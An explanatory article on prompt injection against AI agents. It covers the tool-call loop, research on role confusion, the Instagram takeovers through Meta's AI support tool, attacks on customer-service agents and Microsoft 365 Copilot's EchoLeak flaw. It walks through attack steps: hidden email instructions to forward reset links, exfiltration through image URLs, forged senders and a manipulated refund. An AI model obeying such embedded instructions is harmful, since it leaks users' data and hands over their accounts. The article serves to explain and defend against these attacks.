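# Prompt injection and agent hijacking: what happens when AI assistants are given sensitive tasks

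## How text can take control of an AI agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model follows it as an instruction. A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word). Companies train these models so that the continuation is a useful response to the requests in the text. That training lets both users and attackers direct a model in plain English.

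When a model can only chat, a successful injection tends to produce an embarrassing or misleading reply. An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools, so it can act as well as answer, for example by sending mail, running code or changing an account. The same attack on an agent can cause someone to lose money, files or an account. *Agent hijacking* is a successful injection that makes an agent take actions the attacker chose. The attacker may need no programming skill, because the malicious text may be a few ordinary sentences in an email or on a web page.

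### The loop that an agent runs

A language model only produces text, so another program has to carry out actions such as sending an email. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the process. The developer gives the model a list of tools, with a name and input format for each. When a task needs a tool, the model writes a structured request, known as a *tool call*, that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The developer's software (or, for some tools, Anthropic's) carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues, possibly making more tool calls, until it writes a final answer.

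On each round of this loop, the software usually resends the whole conversation, including the original messages and the model's earlier output, and adds the new result. The model therefore reads one growing text, called the *context window*, which contains both instructions and outside data.

OpenAI's documentation for its gpt-oss models includes a complete example. The text starts with a system message containing background facts such as the date. In the next message, the developer asks for a friendly tone and lists three tools. The user then asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes a short note that it needs the weather tool, then a tool call with the city filled in. Software looks up the weather and appends the result, which is sunny and 20 degrees. All of this goes back to the model as one string, and the model continues it with an answer to the user's question.

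A tool can return anything it fetches, from a harmless temperature reading to a stranger's web page or forty unread emails. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, sorts an agent's inputs by how far the agent should trust them. It classes the developer's and user's messages as trusted and tool results as untrusted, because the agent does not fully control the sources of those results. Both kinds of input end up in the same context window.

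### Why labels in the text do not settle who has authority

Developers label the parts of a model's input. In OpenAI's format, special tokens open each message and name its role. The roles rank from highest to lowest authority as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The model should treat a tool result as information, never as a command. But the labels are also tokens in the sequence, and nothing outside the model uses them to block low-ranking instructions, so the ranking depends on how well training has taught the model to follow it.

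Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters to find out what role labels do. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in five different role labels in turn, then trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same under every label, the probe could learn only from differences that the label itself caused.

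They then ran the probe on text from 200 real conversations, with the users' messages relabelled as tool output, as a command hidden in a web page would be. The probe should have stopped classifying the messages as user text, but it still gave them a 76–88% probability of being user text and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. In a smaller test on one model, they removed all the labels, and passages of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning at 83%, compared with 85% with the correct labels. Inside these models, the signal for who is speaking follows the style of the text far more than its label.

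The signal also predicted whether an attack would succeed. Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a private file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied the wording around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack worked 2% of the time when the command registered least like user text and 70% when it registered most like it. The study covered only four mid-sized open models, and its probe picks up only one sort of internal signal. The largest commercial models may do better. Still, the account explains why models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks fall to human testers who keep trying, a pattern Ye and colleagues point to. If a model has mostly learned to recognise familiar attacks, it will miss those with unfamiliar wording.

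Training helps a lot. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions of different priority, which raised its average robustness over 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Models differ from one another by much more than that. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 1,824 scenarios in which a tool result contained an instruction the user had not authorised. On average, the models resisted these instructions 69.6% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every time, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 did so in 97.2% of cases, and Qwen 3 235B, an open-weight model, in 5.4%.

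That average includes many minor failures, such as answering in a different language because a web page contained an instruction to do so. Models resisted attempts to change the format of their answers 49.8% of the time and attempts to make them disclose information 80.3% of the time. Adding a detailed warning about injection to the developer's message raised the average from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the gain varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 went from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B barely changed.

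A perfect score is a real achievement, but it is a score against a fixed set of injections built from templates. A real attacker can rewrite the text after each failure. If a single attempt works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. (Attempts are rarely independent, and an attacker who learns from failures should do better than this.)

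### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A poorly written website might look up a username by pasting whatever the visitor typed into the middle of an SQL command. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command of their own, the quotation mark ends the username early and the database runs the visitor's command. *Parameterised queries* reliably prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the username and sends the username separately, so the database treats it as a value whatever characters it contains.

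Prompt injection takes its name from this older attack. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, had the job of translating a passage into French. The passage contained an order to write something else, and GPT-3 obeyed the passage. A day later the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name and set the two attacks side by side. Programs that used GPT-3 were pasting a stranger's text into their own instructions, just as careless websites did with SQL. (Willison later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining the term four months earlier.)

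Willison hoped for the same fix, with instructions passed to the model in one slot and data in another. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had two such slots, and that injections in the data slot still worked. Within days, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". In April 2023 he added a note to the first post saying the two-slot fix was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

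The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security, came to a similar view in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing the two attacks misleads security staff who know SQL injection well. A database engine treats commands and values differently, so a fix can enforce the difference, whereas a language model uses all of its input in the same way, to predict the next token. Filters that look for attacks, training that favours the developer's instructions and markers that highlight the data make attacks harder, but they don't give the model an underlying distinction between instructions and data. On this argument, prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

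The word "may" is needed because the argument rests on how present models work and is not a proof about every possible model. A future design could carry the source of each word through the computation in a way that style cannot override. Developers can also build the separation in ordinary software around the model, as a design called CaMeL does. But the argument does weaken the case for shipping an agent with broad permissions and waiting for a patch. David C advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what those can do. He adds that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. As a warning, he points to SQL injection, which became known in the 1990s. Attacks peaked only around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of them had dealt with the risk.

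### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Goodside's translation trick is an example of *direct prompt injection*, in which the attacker types the text into the conversation with the model. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker puts the text in content that the model reads while working for someone else. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve the application. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter gives the CV to the model as part of their normal work.

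*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on a commercial product. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, could sit in a sidebar of the Edge browser and read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in a part of a page's code that visitors don't see, and Bing Chat followed them. In one test, the instructions told it to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion, but not how to persuade the user to reveal it. Bing Chat made small talk about the user's plans and job, asked the user, a journalist, whether they wrote under a pen name, and then offered a link with the name encoded in it.

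Bing Chat would end a session when a user typed in a known trick for getting round its rules, but the same sort of text worked when it came from a web page. The researchers demonstrated these attacks without reporting success rates. They used pages on their own machines, so they put no members of the public at risk. Their injections into GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, were much less effective in larger projects.

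A *jailbreak* is a prompt by which a user gets a model to break its own content rules, for example by explaining how to make a weapon. It need not involve a third party's data or permissions. An injection can borrow the wording of a jailbreak, but the victims differ. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that many developers confuse the two and dismiss both, reasoning that a model giving out a recipe for napalm embarrasses the model company and not them. That reasoning doesn't apply to a developer whose agent reads customers' email, because an injection could expose those customers' data.

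### An inbox with a hostile email in it

Suppose a user asks her assistant to summarise the morning's email. One of the messages comes from a stranger. Most of it is a routine enquiry, but in one paragraph the stranger addresses the assistant and claims that the user wants her password-reset emails forwarded to an outside address and then deleted.

In the simplest case, the assistant can read mail and do nothing else. The context window holds the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model proposes a tool call to fetch new messages, and the software fetches them and adds all ten, including the one with the stranger's paragraph, to the context window. The model then writes what comes next. If things go well, it writes a summary and perhaps mentions that one email contains a strange request. If the injection works, it tries to forward the reset emails, but the attempt fails because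 the software has no tool for sending mail. The attacker can still try to influence the summary. A differently worded email could get the model to leave out a message from the bank or present a fraudulent link as urgent. That is real harm, but it still depends on the user reading the summary and acting on it.

Now add permission to search the mailbox and send mail. The first steps are the same, and then:

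1. The model proposes a search for password-reset emails. The software runs it with the user's login, and the text of those emails joins the context window.
2. The model proposes an email to the outside address with that text in it. The software sends it. As far as the mail server can tell, the user wrote to someone.
3. The software adds a line confirming that the message went out.
4. The model writes a normal summary of the morning's mail, and the user reads it and gets on with her day.

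Suppose the attacker had asked a website to reset the user's password shortly before the assistant ran. The emails the assistant sent out would then include the reset link, which the attacker could use to take over that account until the link expired. No one would have had to break into anything, because the mail server accepted a valid login and the software ran valid tool calls. Chu (2026) makes the general point in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that the harm comes from a combination of actions, each of which the agent had permission to take. A check that looks at one action at a time will tend to miss it.

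An attack can also spread from one assistant to another if they have permission to send email. Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant that could read and send email and look up contacts, then gave it a message containing instructions to forward that message. The assistant sent it to people in the address book, whose own assistants might read it and do the same.

### Whose authority the agent uses

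Computer security calls a program in this position a "confused deputy." *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare wanted its compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) to keep usage statistics, so it let the compiler write files in the directory where it was installed. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler had permission to change that file, although the customer didn't, so it overwrote the billing records.

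A *confused deputy* is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. Hardy blamed the problem on the compiler's design, because it "serves two masters" and could not keep their permissions apart. He proposed using a *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for their own output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because they had none.

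The inbox assistant is the user's deputy, and the stranger uses its authority. Meta's support assistant, which attackers used to take over Instagram accounts, similarly had power over accounts that the people typing to it did not own. Hardy's solution is hard to apply to language models. A programmer can examine a compiler and determine on whose behalf it writes each file. But a model generates a tool call from its whole context window at once, and the call doesn't record which sentence led to it. This is why David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

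If developers can't prevent the confusion, they can limit the harm by giving the deputy fewer permissions. *Least privilege* is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. An assistant that only summarises email, for example, doesn't need permission to send it. David C reports a stricter version, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person would have. After opening the stranger's email, the assistant could do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't search the mailbox.

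A quicker test, aimed at data theft, is whether an agent has what Willison calls the *lethal trifecta*: private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Sending private data to a place the attacker controls is known as *exfiltration*. A tool that can read and send email provides all three elements by itself. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, but blocking every way out is harder than it looks. Willison notes that any web request can carry stolen data in its address, and loading an image is a web request. The read-only assistant above can therefore still leak data if its app displays images from the web. The test doesn't cover other kinds of damage, such as when an agent harms its user by deleting files or making payments.

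All of these limits make an agent less useful, because people want it to act on what it reads. A user who asks her assistant to deal with a supplier's email wants the email to influence what the assistant does. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks like this, where the agent has to decide what to do based on what it finds. None combined trustworthy protection with useful work and quick responses. Several had looked strong on earlier benchmarks because they shut out retrieved text, which the agent needed for these tasks.

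## Meta's support assistant and the hijacked Instagram accounts

In the spring of 2026, thieves took over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts through an AI support tool that Meta, Instagram's owner, offered to people who could not log in. They gave the tool someone else's username and their own email address, and Meta's systems sent a password reset link to that address. The attack was simpler than the hostile email in the inbox example, because the thieves typed their requests themselves, hid nothing, and asked for something the tool was built to provide. That makes the case hard to classify, and Meta, journalists and security researchers have disagreed about how much the AI had to do with it.

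### How an AI tool came to reset passwords

Instagram users who lost an account had long struggled to get help from Meta. Complaints to New York's attorney general about account takeovers on Meta's platforms rose from 73 in 2019 to 783 in 2023, according to a letter from state attorneys general published by their national association, NAAG (2024). Hacked users sued later in 2024. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2024), they blamed layoffs in late 2022 and early 2023, which they said had decimated Meta's customer support team.

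Meta announced a first test of an AI support assistant, on Facebook only, in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025). It also said its systems had become better at recognising a user's usual device and familiar locations, and that users could now send an optional selfie video to prove their identity. On March 19, 2026, Meta launched the assistant in every country where its Meta AI chatbot was available (Meta, 2026). The assistant typically replied in under five seconds and could act on some requests, including password resets.

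In its March post, Meta said the assistant could handle password requests and similar tasks on Facebook immediately, and on Instagram "in the future". Its product page, *Customer support*, also listed them as "coming soon to Instagram". Most coverage nevertheless says that this launch gave the assistant power over Instagram passwords. In the same post, Meta announced a separate rollout for people who could not log in, which included Instagram in "select cases" in the US and Canada. This is the likelier route for the thefts, because someone stealing an account starts out logged out of it. In later letters to state officials, Meta called the tool High Touch Support, an "AI-assisted account recovery system".

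### Six weeks of thefts

Meta dates the first thefts to April 17, but users of the messaging app Telegram may have known of the method earlier. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a finding by the news site 404 Media that Telegram users had been discussing it since March. If some of them used it before April 17, Meta's count omits their victims.

One motive was money. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that short Instagram usernames sell for large sums, and that the hackers claimed to have taken a number of them with a combined resale value of over half a million dollars. The method became widely known in the last days of May, when intruders took over several prominent accounts, including those of the Obama White House, which had posted nothing since 2017, the retailer Sephora, and John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force.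 Pro-Iranian images appeared on some of the accounts.

On Sunday, May 31, instructions spread across several Telegram channels, and Meta says it discovered the flaw that day. The next day, 404 Media published the first press report, *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, and Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company had resolved the issue. Meta's shares fell by more than 5%. Reuters' *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* linked the drop to the incident and to existing worries about the company's AI spending. On June 5 Meta wrote to state attorneys general, and a week later it wrote to users.

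The evidence linking the AI tool to the takeovers of famous accounts is weaker than most headlines suggested. 404 Media wrote only that the takeovers "coincide" with the hackers' claims. The Telegram account that posted a video of the method also linked to screenshots of the defaced accounts. That is decent evidence, but it comes from people who were boasting. Stone disputed that the AI had helped anyone hijack world leaders' accounts, according to a BBC report relayed in Android Central's *Meta AI was used to steal many high-profile Instagram accounts*.

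An intruder could read a user's direct messages, contact details and date of birth, and in some cases get into linked Facebook and Threads accounts. Meta told the attorneys general that it did not know what, if anything, the intruders had looked at. Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, told Reuters that it took her 5 to 10 minutes to get her account back. Others told 404 Media that they could not find a way to reach a human.

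### From a chat to a reset link

The hackers' video, as Krebs on Security and NDTV's *Hackers Trick Meta's AI To Infiltrate Instagram Accounts* describe it, shows a short sequence:

1. The attacker connects through a VPN, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from somewhere else, and picks a location near the account owner's home.
2. The attacker starts a password reset for the owner's username and chooses to chat with the assistant.
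3. The attacker asks the assistant to link the account to a new email address, which the attacker controls.
4. The assistant sends a one-time code to the new address, and the attacker types the code into the chat.
5. The assistant provides a password reset link. The attacker sets a new password and logs in.

The code in step 4 confirmed only that the person in the chat could read mail at the address they had just supplied. In a normal reset, the company sends the code to an address the owner registered earlier, so receiving it is good evidence of ownership. Here the attacker chose the address, so the code was no evidence that they owned the account.

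The system should have compared the new address with the one on file. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), sent to Nebraska's attorney general, likewise says the system should have rejected requests that supplied an address that had never belonged to the account, but sent a reset link instead. The letter does not mention the code or the linking of a new address, so the video may show a step that Meta left out. The comparison belonged between steps 3 and 4, in the server software that sends codes and links, where it would have run regardless of what the assistant had agreed to in the chat.

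Location was the only obstacle the attackers had to get around. Engadget inferred that the tool gave weight to where a request came from, which fits Meta's remarks in December about familiar locations. Location is a useful warning sign. In its March launch post, Meta described an AI system that had stopped a takeover after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. But an attacker can remove the first of those signs with a VPN subscription, which costs a few dollars a month.

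A reset link works much like one of Hardy's capabilities, since whoever holds it can change the password. Sending the link to the registered mailbox limits it to someone who can already open that mailbox. That limit no longer applies once the person requesting the link can choose where it is sent.

### How many accounts, and what protected the others

The figure of 20,225 comes from the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), where Meta entered it as the total number of people affected, including 30 in Maine. Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) first reported the filing and said Meta had notified "at least" that many people. But in the Nebraska letter, which covers 37 users, Meta called its count an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the real owners. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected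 over to 20,000 accounts* includes both versions.

"Up to 20,225" is the better reading because of how Meta counted. It included an account if someone had reset the password through the tool, the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, and an outsider had probably got in. The count excludes people with two-factor authentication whose passwords were changed by a stranger, and anyone whose account was hijacked before April 17. So the number of people affected could well exceed 20,225, even if the number of accounts entered in those six weeks does not.

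The Maine entry doesn't break down the total by country. Nebraska and Maine together have about 3.4 million people and 67 affected users. At that rate, the whole US would have roughly 7,000, so the total probably includes many people abroad, though two small states are a weak basis for an estimate.

The attack almost certainly failed on accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof at login, such as a code from the owner's phone, in addition to the password. Meta told the attorneys general that intruders could log in only where the owner had not enabled it. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video also said their method failed on every account that had it, and people advertising an exploit have no reason to understate its reach. Engadget nevertheless reported that the attack worked even on these accounts, and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked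 high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* described two-factor authentication as "bypassed entirely". The mistake may have come from the one-time code. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that changing the email address let the hackers complete two-factor authentication, but that code was part of the recovery process. The second factor is required later, when someone tries to log in with the new password.

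Reports also conflict about when Meta stopped the attack. The Decoder reported an emergency fix on the evening of Friday, May 29, two days before Meta says it discovered the problem. Meta's date is more credible, since a company lawyer gave it to state officials in a signed letter, and Krebs on Security reported that the instructions were spreading on May 31. Meta may still have made a partial change earlier. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, citing TechCrunch, says that on Tuesday, June 2, more users reported losing their accounts and people on Telegram claimed that the method still worked. Some of those users' reports may have resulted from Meta's own clean-up, which forced a security check and a password reset on every potentially affected account.

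Part of the confusion comes from the word "fixed". According to the Nebraska letter, Meta turned the tool off on May 31 and cancelled the outstanding reset links. The letter, dated June 5, describes the repair of the email check as something Meta would do before relaunching the tool. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users on June 12, said that the company had fixed the bug. Stone's statement of June 1 therefore described a shutdown, and the code was repaired later.

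The claim about fake selfie videos has the least support and is best treated as unconfirmed. The CyberSec Guru's *The Meta AI exploit*, a post on a security blog, reports that when Meta's identity check asked for a selfie video, attackers made one by running the victim's public photos through an AI video generator. The post's evidence is images from X. The Decoder repeated the claim and credited the blog, and Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) qualified it with "apparently". The claim is possible, because Meta did offer selfie videos as a recovery option. But attackers could exploit the flaw Meta described without a selfie, and Meta's letter does not mention one.

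### Whether this was prompt injection

Security experts told Reuters that the attack was a prompt injection, and The Decoder called it a prompt injection "at its core". It fits a literal reading of the definition, because an attacker typed text and the model acted on it. But a support assistant is supposed to act on what users type, and the term is not much use if it covers every dishonest request. A narrower test is whether the attacker's text got the model to depart from its developer's instructions, and Meta has not told the attorneys general or its users enough to settle whether this happened. In the message from their video, which 404 Media reproduced, the hackers briefly and politely asked the assistant to link an address, without claiming special authority or trying to cancel its rules. Willison (2026), who gave prompt injection its name, thought the case hardly qualified.

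A stronger reason to doubt the label is that a real owner who has lost access to an old mailbox might send exactly the same message as the thief. Nothing in the text shows which of them owns the account. Better training can teach a model to notice a suspicious command in a web page, but not to tell two identical messages apart.

Meta said the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that a bug in a "separate code path" had skipped the comparison of addresses. If so, the repair is small, and the assistant can return to use once engineers restore the comparison. The explanation is plausible and fits both the flow in the video and the repair Meta promised. But it is a generous description of a tool whose only safeguard against theft was in code that did not work. The assistant could use a function that sent reset links to any address, and for six weeks no test or alarm at Meta caught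 the problem.

The CyberSec Guru called the case a confused deputy. The term fits well because the assistant could start a reset for any account, which the thief couldn't do. On this view, Meta should make each reset depend on what the person asking can prove, regardless of what the assistant has permission to do. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift blamed the permissions, telling Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Willison similarly advised that a company shouldn't let its support bot carry out a whole account takeover in one go. Removing that power would have stopped the thefts even with the bug in place, but it would also have left the users for whom Meta built the tool without help.

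These explanations are compatible, and all of them lead to changes in ordinary software or permissions. If the incident is seen only as prompt injection, the obvious fixes are filters and more training, which would have helped a little, but a thief could have kept asking.

### A web form or a human with the same bug

If Meta's account is right, a plain web form with no language model, connected to the same code, would have sent the same links because the server would still have skipped the comparison. Chat may have made the mistake easier to overlook. A designer who adds a box for a new email address to a recovery form has to think about who will fill it in, whereas in a chat anyone can bring up a new address at any point. This is a guess, as Meta has not explained how the bug survived.

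Attackers also talk human support staff into handing over accounts, as Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, pointed out to Krebs on Security. The Next Web argued that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity. Some would have, but an employee who typed the thief's address into the same faulty system would have triggered the same link. The more important difference between the assistant and human staff is probably speed. Meta's upper figure works out at about 450 resets a day over the six weeks, though the thefts may have been concentrated at the end of May. With human agents, a thief would have had to spend far longer on each account, and a support team that received hundreds of requests a day to send links to unfamiliar addresses might have become suspicious.

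### Tests of other companies' support agents

Some other companies' support systems also have weak identity checks. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes tests that Inti De Ceukelaire presented at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference. De Ceukelaire is a founding member of Intigriti, which runs bug bounty programmes, where firms pay outsiders to report flaws. The tests earned over $50,000 in bounties in a few weekends, without automated scanning tools.

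Many of the attacks barely involved the language model. Some agents that answered email identified the sender by the visible "From" line, which a sender can forge. An attacker could put the victim's address there and copy in their own, and the agent would look up the victim's account and send a reply that the attacker also received. Where a company did authenticate its mail, De Ceukelaire could sometimes send a message with two "From" addresses. The mail system checked the attacker's address, but the agent used the victim's address to look up the account.

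Codes were vulnerable too. One agent emailed a code to the account owner and allowed only a few guesses, but writing the email address in a different valid form gave three more, because the software that counted guesses treated it as a new address. De Ceukelaire also took over an account through one company's automated phone line by trying possible values for the last four digits of a Social Security number, of which there are only 10,000.

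Other attacks were prompt injection in the full sense. In one, the attacker sends a company's support inbox an email that appears to come from another service and says in plain language what to do with that service's next email. The attacker then requests a password reset for the company's account at the service. When the genuine code arrives, an agent that remembers the first email sends the code to the attacker. Checking the second email would not help, because it really does come from the service.

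De Ceukelaire also targeted the human reviewers whom companies add as a safeguard. An email can carry both a formatted and a plain-text version of its body, so the reviewer can see a routine request in the formatted version while the agent reads an instruction in the plain one. An attacker can also forge a quoted reply so the support console displays it as an approval from a colleague. In the write-up's example, the agent pays a $4,200 refund.

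The write-up does not give the number of companies tested or the share that failed, so it can't show how common these flaws are. Some scenarios are illustrations, and Intigriti has a commercial interest in companies worrying about them. The bounties are better evidence, because firms rarely pay for reports they think are wrong. A similar mixture of flaws appeared in December 2025, when the security firm Pen Test Partners published its findings on the chatbot of the train operator Eurostar. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* lists flaws that included prompt injection and an ordinary web flaw, the failure to verify chat IDs.

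### Putting the identity check outside the model

An assistant can help with account recovery without being able to decide who owns an account. When a user reports a lost password, the model's tool call contains only the username. The server looks up the registered email address and sends the recovery link there. The model cannot supply a different address, so whatever a thief types in the chat, the worst result is an unwanted email to the real owner.

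Users who have lost their mailbox need another way to recover their accounts, and this is where Meta's tool failed. The Decoder suggested a confirmation sent to the original address or a notification on a device that Meta had already verified. The server would run that check itself, record the result where the model cannot write, and refuse to send a link to a new address until the record showed a pass. The model could explain the steps and answer questions, but its assessment that the user seemed genuine would not affect whether the link was sent.

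De Ceukelaire's results show that such a check must also be well designed. The server should use a single form of the email address for the identity check, the account lookup and the reply. It should count wrong guesses per account, combining those made by chat and by phone. It shouldn't accept a caller's phone number or four digits of an identity number as proof.

Strict rules also hurt some real owners, who have lost access to their email, their phone and every device Meta recognises. They wait days for a human to look at their case, or never get back in. Their complaints led Meta to automate recovery, and a company that wants to help them in seconds will always be tempted to accept weaker proof.

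### What followed

The breach notices are the best-documented legal consequence so far. As of early December 2026, no regulatory inquiry or lawsuit over the incident seems to have surfaced. The class action over hacked accounts dates from 2024, long before Meta launched the tool.

Meta told the attorneys general in June that it was reviewing similar recovery processes across its platforms. It is unclear whether High Touch Support has returned. Meta continued to use AI for other support. On August 4, Lieberman (2026) announced in *Meta AI Developer Assistant Now Available for Developer Support* that an AI assistant had become the primary support path for outside developers who build on Meta's platforms. The assistant helps them troubleshoot and handle compliance requirements.

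## EchoLeak, an email that could take files from Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Only an organisation's own staff can log in to the assistant, but an attacker could exploit the flaw by sending one of them an email. This makes EchoLeak a much clearer case of indirect prompt injection than the Instagram thefts, in which the thieves typed their requests straight into Meta's support chat. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, but it has no known victims.

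### From an email to a leaked secret

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The model behind it has no built-in information about a particular company's projects, so before answering, Copilot searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. It then copies relevant passages into the context window beside the user's question. Engineers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*. Emails from strangers are in the same mailbox, so the search can return them too.

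Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the researchers' own account of the attack:

1. The attacker emails an employee. Microsoft had a filter for catching prompt injections, and it failed to stop this email.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot an unrelated question, perhaps about the company's leave policy. Copilot's search returns part of the attacker's email along with internal material.
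3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It picks out the most sensitive text in its context window and adds it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server.
4. Copilot's reply presents that address as the location of an image. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request carries the private text out of the company.
5. The attacker's server records the address, and the attacker reads the text from the log.

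The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image in an otherwise normal answer.

Search systems of this kind usually convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then return the passages closest to the question. A short email on one subject would therefore come up only for questions on that subject. To make the second step more likely to work, Aim's researchers wrote a very long email covering many routine workplace topics and repeated their instructions under each. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no figure for how often.

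The attacker could get only what was in Copilot's context window at that moment. Ravia says this included the chat history, any documents Copilot had fetched for the conversation, and background details such as the names of the user and organisation. So the employee's questions largely determined what an attacker could steal. A web address also holds a limited amount of text, so one reply would more likely have leaked a password or a few sentences than a whole file.

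### Why no click was necessary

A *zero-click* attack needs no click or approval from the victim. The employee didn't have to open the attacker's email, follow a link or agree to anything, but they did have to use Copilot. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public material, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume that the victim asks it something at least occasionally. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, gave Fortune a slightly different account, reported by Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, in which Copilot scans email in the background and finds the instructions without a question from the user. Ravia's account is more technical and probably more accurate. The difference matters little to a company that pays for Copilot, because someone there will soon ask it a question.

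Aim's first working version needed a click because Copilot's reply contained a link instead of an image. This resembled an older attack. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher found in February 2024 that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot search a user's inbox and hide what it found in a clickable link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Zenity Labs, the research arm of another AI security company, noted that researchers had known the techniques in EchoLeak for 12 to 24 months. Ravia's description of EchoLeak as the first practical attack on an application built on a language model is therefore too broad. The claim that it was the first zero-click attack of this kind on a widely used assistant is more defensible.

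### The ordinary web faults

Much of Aim's work went into getting the data out, and the faults that allowed this were familiar from ordinary websites.

Microsoft had expected replies to contain dangerous links, so Copilot removed links to outside sites before the user could see them. But Copilot writes its replies in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, which has more than one way to write a link. Microsoft's software recognised only the usual way, so links written in other ways got through, as did images.

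The next obstacle was the *content security policy*, a website's list of the places from which the browser may load material. The attacker's server was not on Copilot's list, so the browser would have blocked any request to it. Several Microsoft services were on the list, and the researchers looked for one that would pass a request along. They first found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation. Then they found a Teams service that would fetch any address included in a request. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

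Reddy and Gujral classify this last fault as *server-side request forgery*, which means getting a server to make a request on the attacker's behalf. It is another example of a confused deputy, because Copilot's policy allowed Teams to supply images, and anyone who could write an address could in effect use that permission through Teams.

The fault specific to AI came earlier, when the model followed a stranger's emailed instructions about what to do with private text. Aim called this an "LLM scope violation". Copilot had all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta, and he described EchoLeak as an extended form of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The attack needed both the injection, which put an address containing private text into Copilot's reply, and the web faults, which let the browser send that address.

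### A working attack, a score of 9.3 and no known victims

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May, and deployed a full fix on its own servers that month. Gruss told Goldman that the five months Microsoft took was "on the (very) high side", and that it took that long partly because of the time needed to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Aim waited for the fix before publishing on June 11.

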